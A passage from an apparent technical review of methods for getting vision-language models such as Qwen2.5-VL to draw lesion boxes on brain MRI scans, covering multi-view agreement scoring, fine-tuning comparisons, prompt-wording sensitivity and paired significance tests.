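2. The model draws boxes on the original and on each copy.
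3. The program maps the boxes from the copies back to the original. On a scan 512 pixels wide, a box from x = 307 to x = 408 in a mirrored copy becomes a box from x = 104 to x = 205.
4. It pairs the boxes from each copy with those from the original, one to one, so that they overlap as much as possible. A pair counts as a match if its IoU is at least 0.1.
5. It gives each box from the original a reliability score.

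If N of the M altered copies contain a match, the score is

reliability = 0.6 × (1 + N) / (M + 1) + 0.4 × (mean IoU of the matches).

The first part measures how often the box recurs, and the 1s count the original scan. The second part measures how closely the matches agree. If five of the seven copies contain a match and the mean IoU is 0.7, the reliability is 0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73. A box with no match scores 0.075.

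The idea is that a real lesion stays in place when the scan tilts by 2 degrees, while an invented one tends to move or vanish. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Bercea and colleagues show Qwen2.5-VL boxing an eye socket as a lesion, and an eye socket is just as visible in a mirrored scan. The formula also penalizes loose agreement only lightly. Seven matches with a mean IoU of 0.2 score 0.68, nearly as much as the five good matches.

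How well the score predicts a good box depends on the model. On NOVA, its correlation with the true IoU was 0.10 for the 3B model and 0.54 for the 72B model. The 3B model was more consistent, with a mean reliability of 0.75 against 0.68, but its boxes were much worse. On BTD, the correlation was about 0.6 for the two larger models and indistinguishable from zero for the two smaller ones. A developer could therefore use the score to flag doubtful boxes from a large model, but not to estimate their IoU, because the 72B model's mean IoU on NOVA was only 0.36 despite its mean reliability of 0.68.

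Li and colleagues also report scores for partial versions of the method, which show where the gain comes from. The table gives results on NOVA.

| Version | 7B, mAP@75 | 72B, mAP@25 | 72B, mAP@75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one answer | 0.036 | 0.411 | 0.065 |
| Plain request, average of eight sampled answers | 0.034 | 0.429 | 0.058 |
| DAPE's prompt, average of eight sampled answers | 0.038 | 0.457 | 0.060 |
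| DAPE's prompt, average over eight views | 0.039 | 0.487 | 0.078 |
| DAPE's prompt, matched boxes, weighted average | 0.063 | 0.493 | 0.101 |
| Full DDL | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.107 |

As the earlier DAPE scores showed, the better prompt made almost no difference at 0.75. Nearly all the improvement there came from the different views and from matching their boxes. The paper's headline gain of 105% is in the first column, where the score rose from 0.036 to 0.075, which is still very low.

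With eight views and a weighted average of matched boxes, the 72B model reached a mAP@75 of about 0.094 with the plain request, compared with 0.101 with DAPE's prompt. The 0.094 is an estimate calculated from percentages in the paper's table. The table repeats the scores for DAPE's prompt where those for the plain request should be, but the percentages beside them differ. Someone with this model and no labelled scans could apparently get most of the improvement in box fit without any prompt search.

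It is less clear why matching improves the fit. As the algorithm is written, DDL returns the original scan's boxes unchanged and only adds reliability scores. Those scores could raise mAP by ranking good boxes first, without making any box more accurate. However, the weighted average does combine coordinates from several views, and it achieves much of the same gain. The paper also describes the final boxes as better aligned with the lesions. Comparing mean IoU before and after matching would show whether the boxes become more accurate, but Li and colleagues report it only for the finished method.

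DDL's main cost is that the model answers eight times per scan, although a server can process the eight views together.

### Prompting or fine-tuning with the same 100 scans

A developer who has 100 labelled scans for a prompt search could fine-tune the model on them instead. Li and colleagues tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

On NOVA, DDL slightly outperformed full fine-tuning at a threshold of 0.25, scoring 0.298 to 0.283 with the 3B model and 0.369 to 0.360 with the 7B model. The gap was wider at 0.75, where the 7B model scored 0.075 with DDL and 0.044 with fine-tuning. On BTD, fine-tuning did much better, raising the 7B model's score from 0.348 to 0.578, while DDL raised it only to 0.383. The fine-tuned score was slightly above the plain score of a model ten times its size.

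The number of conditions probably explains much of this difference. A hundred scans give about 33 examples of each tumour type in BTD. In NOVA they can cover at most 100 of the 281 conditions, usually with a single example each. Fine-tuning still improved both models on NOVA, so some of its benefit carried over to unfamiliar diseases.

The comparison also favours DDL in two ways. DDL combined eight answers per scan, while the fine-tuned models seem to have given one. Li and colleagues also don't report results for fine-tuned models combined with agreement across views, though that method works with any model that draws boxes.

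The other advantage comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Li and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA's added weights start out with no effect on the model, and training at this rate barely changed that, since no LoRA score in the table differs from the plain request's by more than 0.011. *MedGround* (2026), which also fine-tunes a Qwen model to draw boxes on medical images, used LoRA of the same size with a rate 200 times higher. That rate isn't necessarily right for 100 brain scans, because the model and data were different, but the LoRA results here are still very weak evidence of what LoRA can do.

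Another option is to train a model on other scans. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink*, trained a 7B medical model on artificial lesions and about 3,700 brain-scan cases from public collections, none of them from NOVA. The model, BrReMark, draws a box, receives the scan with that box marked on it, and checks its finding. At a threshold of 0.3, its mAP on NOVA was 33.1 out of 100, compared with 5.2 for the model it started from and 37.0 for the plain Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It drew 285 false boxes, while the larger model drew 525. But its boxes fitted less well, and at a threshold of 0.5 it scored 13.3, compared with 21.3 for the larger model.

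How well a fine-tuned model locates things depends on what its training examples contain. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions and answers without boxes, and the model stopped giving boxes when asked. Training on the box format brought the boxes back, but in the wrong places. The model located things properly only when the training mix included a small share of correct boxes.

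### One wording per method

Each row for a hand-written method in the main table represents one prompt. Li and colleagues print the plain request and many of the prompts from their search, but they describe each hand-written method in a single line. The chain-of-thought prompt, for example, "guides models to break down reasoning into sequential steps". A reader can't tell whether it also kept the instructions about JSON and "no target", or where it told the model to put its answer. The description of VISER mentions a three-way partition of the image, but Izadi and colleagues drew three lines, which made four bands.

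*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much prompt wording can matter in a different task, steering a simulated car. The VLMs saw pictures of the road and chose among actions such as stop, slow and left. The researchers compared six prompt wordings and recorded how often each model chose its most common action. A model that scores 100% chooses the same action whatever the picture shows. The table covers five of the wordings, with 100 requests per result.

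| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 98% | 89% |
| Chain-of-thought | 48% | 49% | – |
| Minimal | – | – | 48% |
| With worked examples | 96% | 64% | 100% |
| Warned against repeating one action | 93% | 44% | 92% |

With worked examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the same action 96% of the time, which on its own might have suggested that it couldn't see the road. With the original prompt, its actions followed the distance to the vehicle ahead. The median gap was 5.0 metres when it chose to stop and 26.8 metres when it chose to slow down. A warning against repetition made it repeat itself far more, but made MiniCPM-V-4.5 repeat itself less.

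These percentages measure variety, and a model can vary its actions without choosing them well. Still, de Curtò and colleagues sensibly conclude that "a single-prompt null result is not evidence about the model". Likewise, one failed chain-of-thought prompt doesn't show that chain-of-thought fails as a method. It failed here with four models on two sets of scans, which makes an accident less likely, but if all eight tests used the same wording, a flaw in that wording could have affected them all.

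Testing several wordings of each method would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the wording. If five chain-of-thought prompts all scored between 0.08 and 0.12 on NOVA with the 3B model, the method would explain the low score. If they ranged from 0.08 to 0.23, the published figure would mostly reflect the wording of one prompt.

The output limit is another possible fault. Li and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, which is plenty for a list of boxes but may not be enough for reasoning followed by a list. De Curtò and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 under the same limit, and the models lost 64% and 60% of their answers because they were cut off. With 4,096 tokens and JSON output, the losses fell to 28% and 0.7%. Both are reasoning models, which write far more than Qwen2.5-VL normally does, so Qwen's losses were probably smaller. Cut-off answers alone would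 explain the 3B model's result on NOVA only if they had removed about 58% of its score.

The paper doesn't report how many answers were unreadable, so we can't tell how large this effect was. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* handles this better by reporting separately how many answers contained a readable box and how well those boxes fitted. With those two numbers for each prompt, we could tell whether the persona made the 32B model miss lesions or just stop writing JSON.

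Extending the comparison to models other than Qwen will also require adapting the format instruction to each model. *Think Before You Locate* (November 2026), a study of medical images, does this.

Different teams report different scores for the plain request. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on NOVA at a threshold of 0.5, Bercea and colleagues report 24.5 out of 100, and Li, Xu and colleagues report 21.3. For the 7B model, Li, Xu and colleagues report 9.8, and Li and colleagues report 13.5 on their 806 scans. These gaps of 3 to 4 points are larger than the 2.3 points that role-play added with the 72B model at the same threshold.

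### Comparing two prompts scan by scan

Even within one set-up, two averages aren't enough to tell whether a difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues average three runs with different random seeds, but for the plain request the model always writes its most probable token, so those runs should be nearly identical. Repeating them doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of patients.

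McNemar's test, a paired test for right-or-wrong results, addresses this by comparing the two prompts on each scan. It uses only the scans where exactly one prompt gives the correct answer, since the others don't help to choose between the prompts. It then calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each prompt were equally likely to be the correct one on each of those scans.

de Curtò and colleagues give a clear example. On 272 images, they compared the model Gemma 4 with a vote that combined it with a second model. The vote corrected 35 of Gemma 4's errors and introduced 4 new ones. If each of those 39 images were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 4 would occur about once in three million tries. For the seven-to-five split between two prompts in the earlier brain-scan example, the corresponding probability is 77%, so it provides no real evidence for either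 prompt.

The same test could be run on role-play with the 72B model. Suppose each NOVA scan is either right or wrong. Scores of 0.411 and 0.466 on 806 scans then mean about 331 and 376 correct scans, a net gain of 45. If role-play fixed 60 scans and spoiled 15, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tries. If it fixed 200 and spoiled 155, chance would do so about once in 50. The averages are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for individual scans.

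A result at the one-in-50 level is weaker evidence when it is one of 62 comparisons. Even if none of the eight methods had any effect, about three comparisons would pass the usual one-in-20 threshold.

For a continuous measure such as IoU, a program can use a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the scan-by-scan differences, much as Giummarra and colleagues did to estimate gains from chance. *GAZE* used this test on NOVA to compare two ways of running Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored 23.9 at a threshold of 0.3 when it answered in one turn, and 29.5 when it could reason over several turns. But 308 of the 906 single-turn runs had failed, mostly through faults at the service that supplied the model, and the averages excluded those scans, so the two scores covered different sets of patients. On the scans that had worked both ways, the difference in IoU was not significant (p =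 0.43).

### Newer models on NOVA

No one appears to have repeated the eight-way comparison on newer models. *GAZE* comes closest, with tests of Gemini and Qwen3.5 models on the full set of NOVA scans in March and April 2026.

Its first result supports the view that results depend on the whole set-up, not just the named method. With a more structured prompt, a fixed JSON schema and better handling of faulty answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.4 mAP at a threshold of 0.3, compared with the 20.2 that Bercea and colleagues had measured for the same model. That gain is larger than any that Li and colleagues found from prompting alone on NOVA. Part of it may come from how each team calculates mAP, because the original scoring code isn't public. The new prompt also asked for a caption and a diagnosis, so more than one thing changed.

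Extra turns of reasoning without tools brought no clear benefit. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 29.4 to 27.6, which was not a significant change, and Qwen3.5-122B went from 39.1 to 38.5. The older Qwen2.5-VL results also showed no gain from more reasoning, but they included steep losses that don't appear here. The newer models may be better at reasoning before they draw a box. The difference may also be partly due to *GAZE* checking each answer against a schema and prompting the model again if part of it is missing, which makes long reasoning less likely to leave an answer without a box.

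Changing what the model could see made a much bigger difference to the strongest model. The viewing tools, such as zoom, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 46.8, and adding searches of medical literature and images raised it to 58.2. Qwen3.5-122B gained only 3 points from the viewing tools, and searches alone cut its score from 39.1 to 20.9.

One case shows how the searches harmed localization. The patient had MELAS, a rare genetic disease that causes stroke-like episodes. Without searching, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly diagnosed a brain tumour, but its box had an IoU of 0.68 with the lesion. After reading abstracts about MELAS, it corrected the diagnosis but moved the box to where the abstracts said such lesions tend to occur, and the IoU fell to 0.05.
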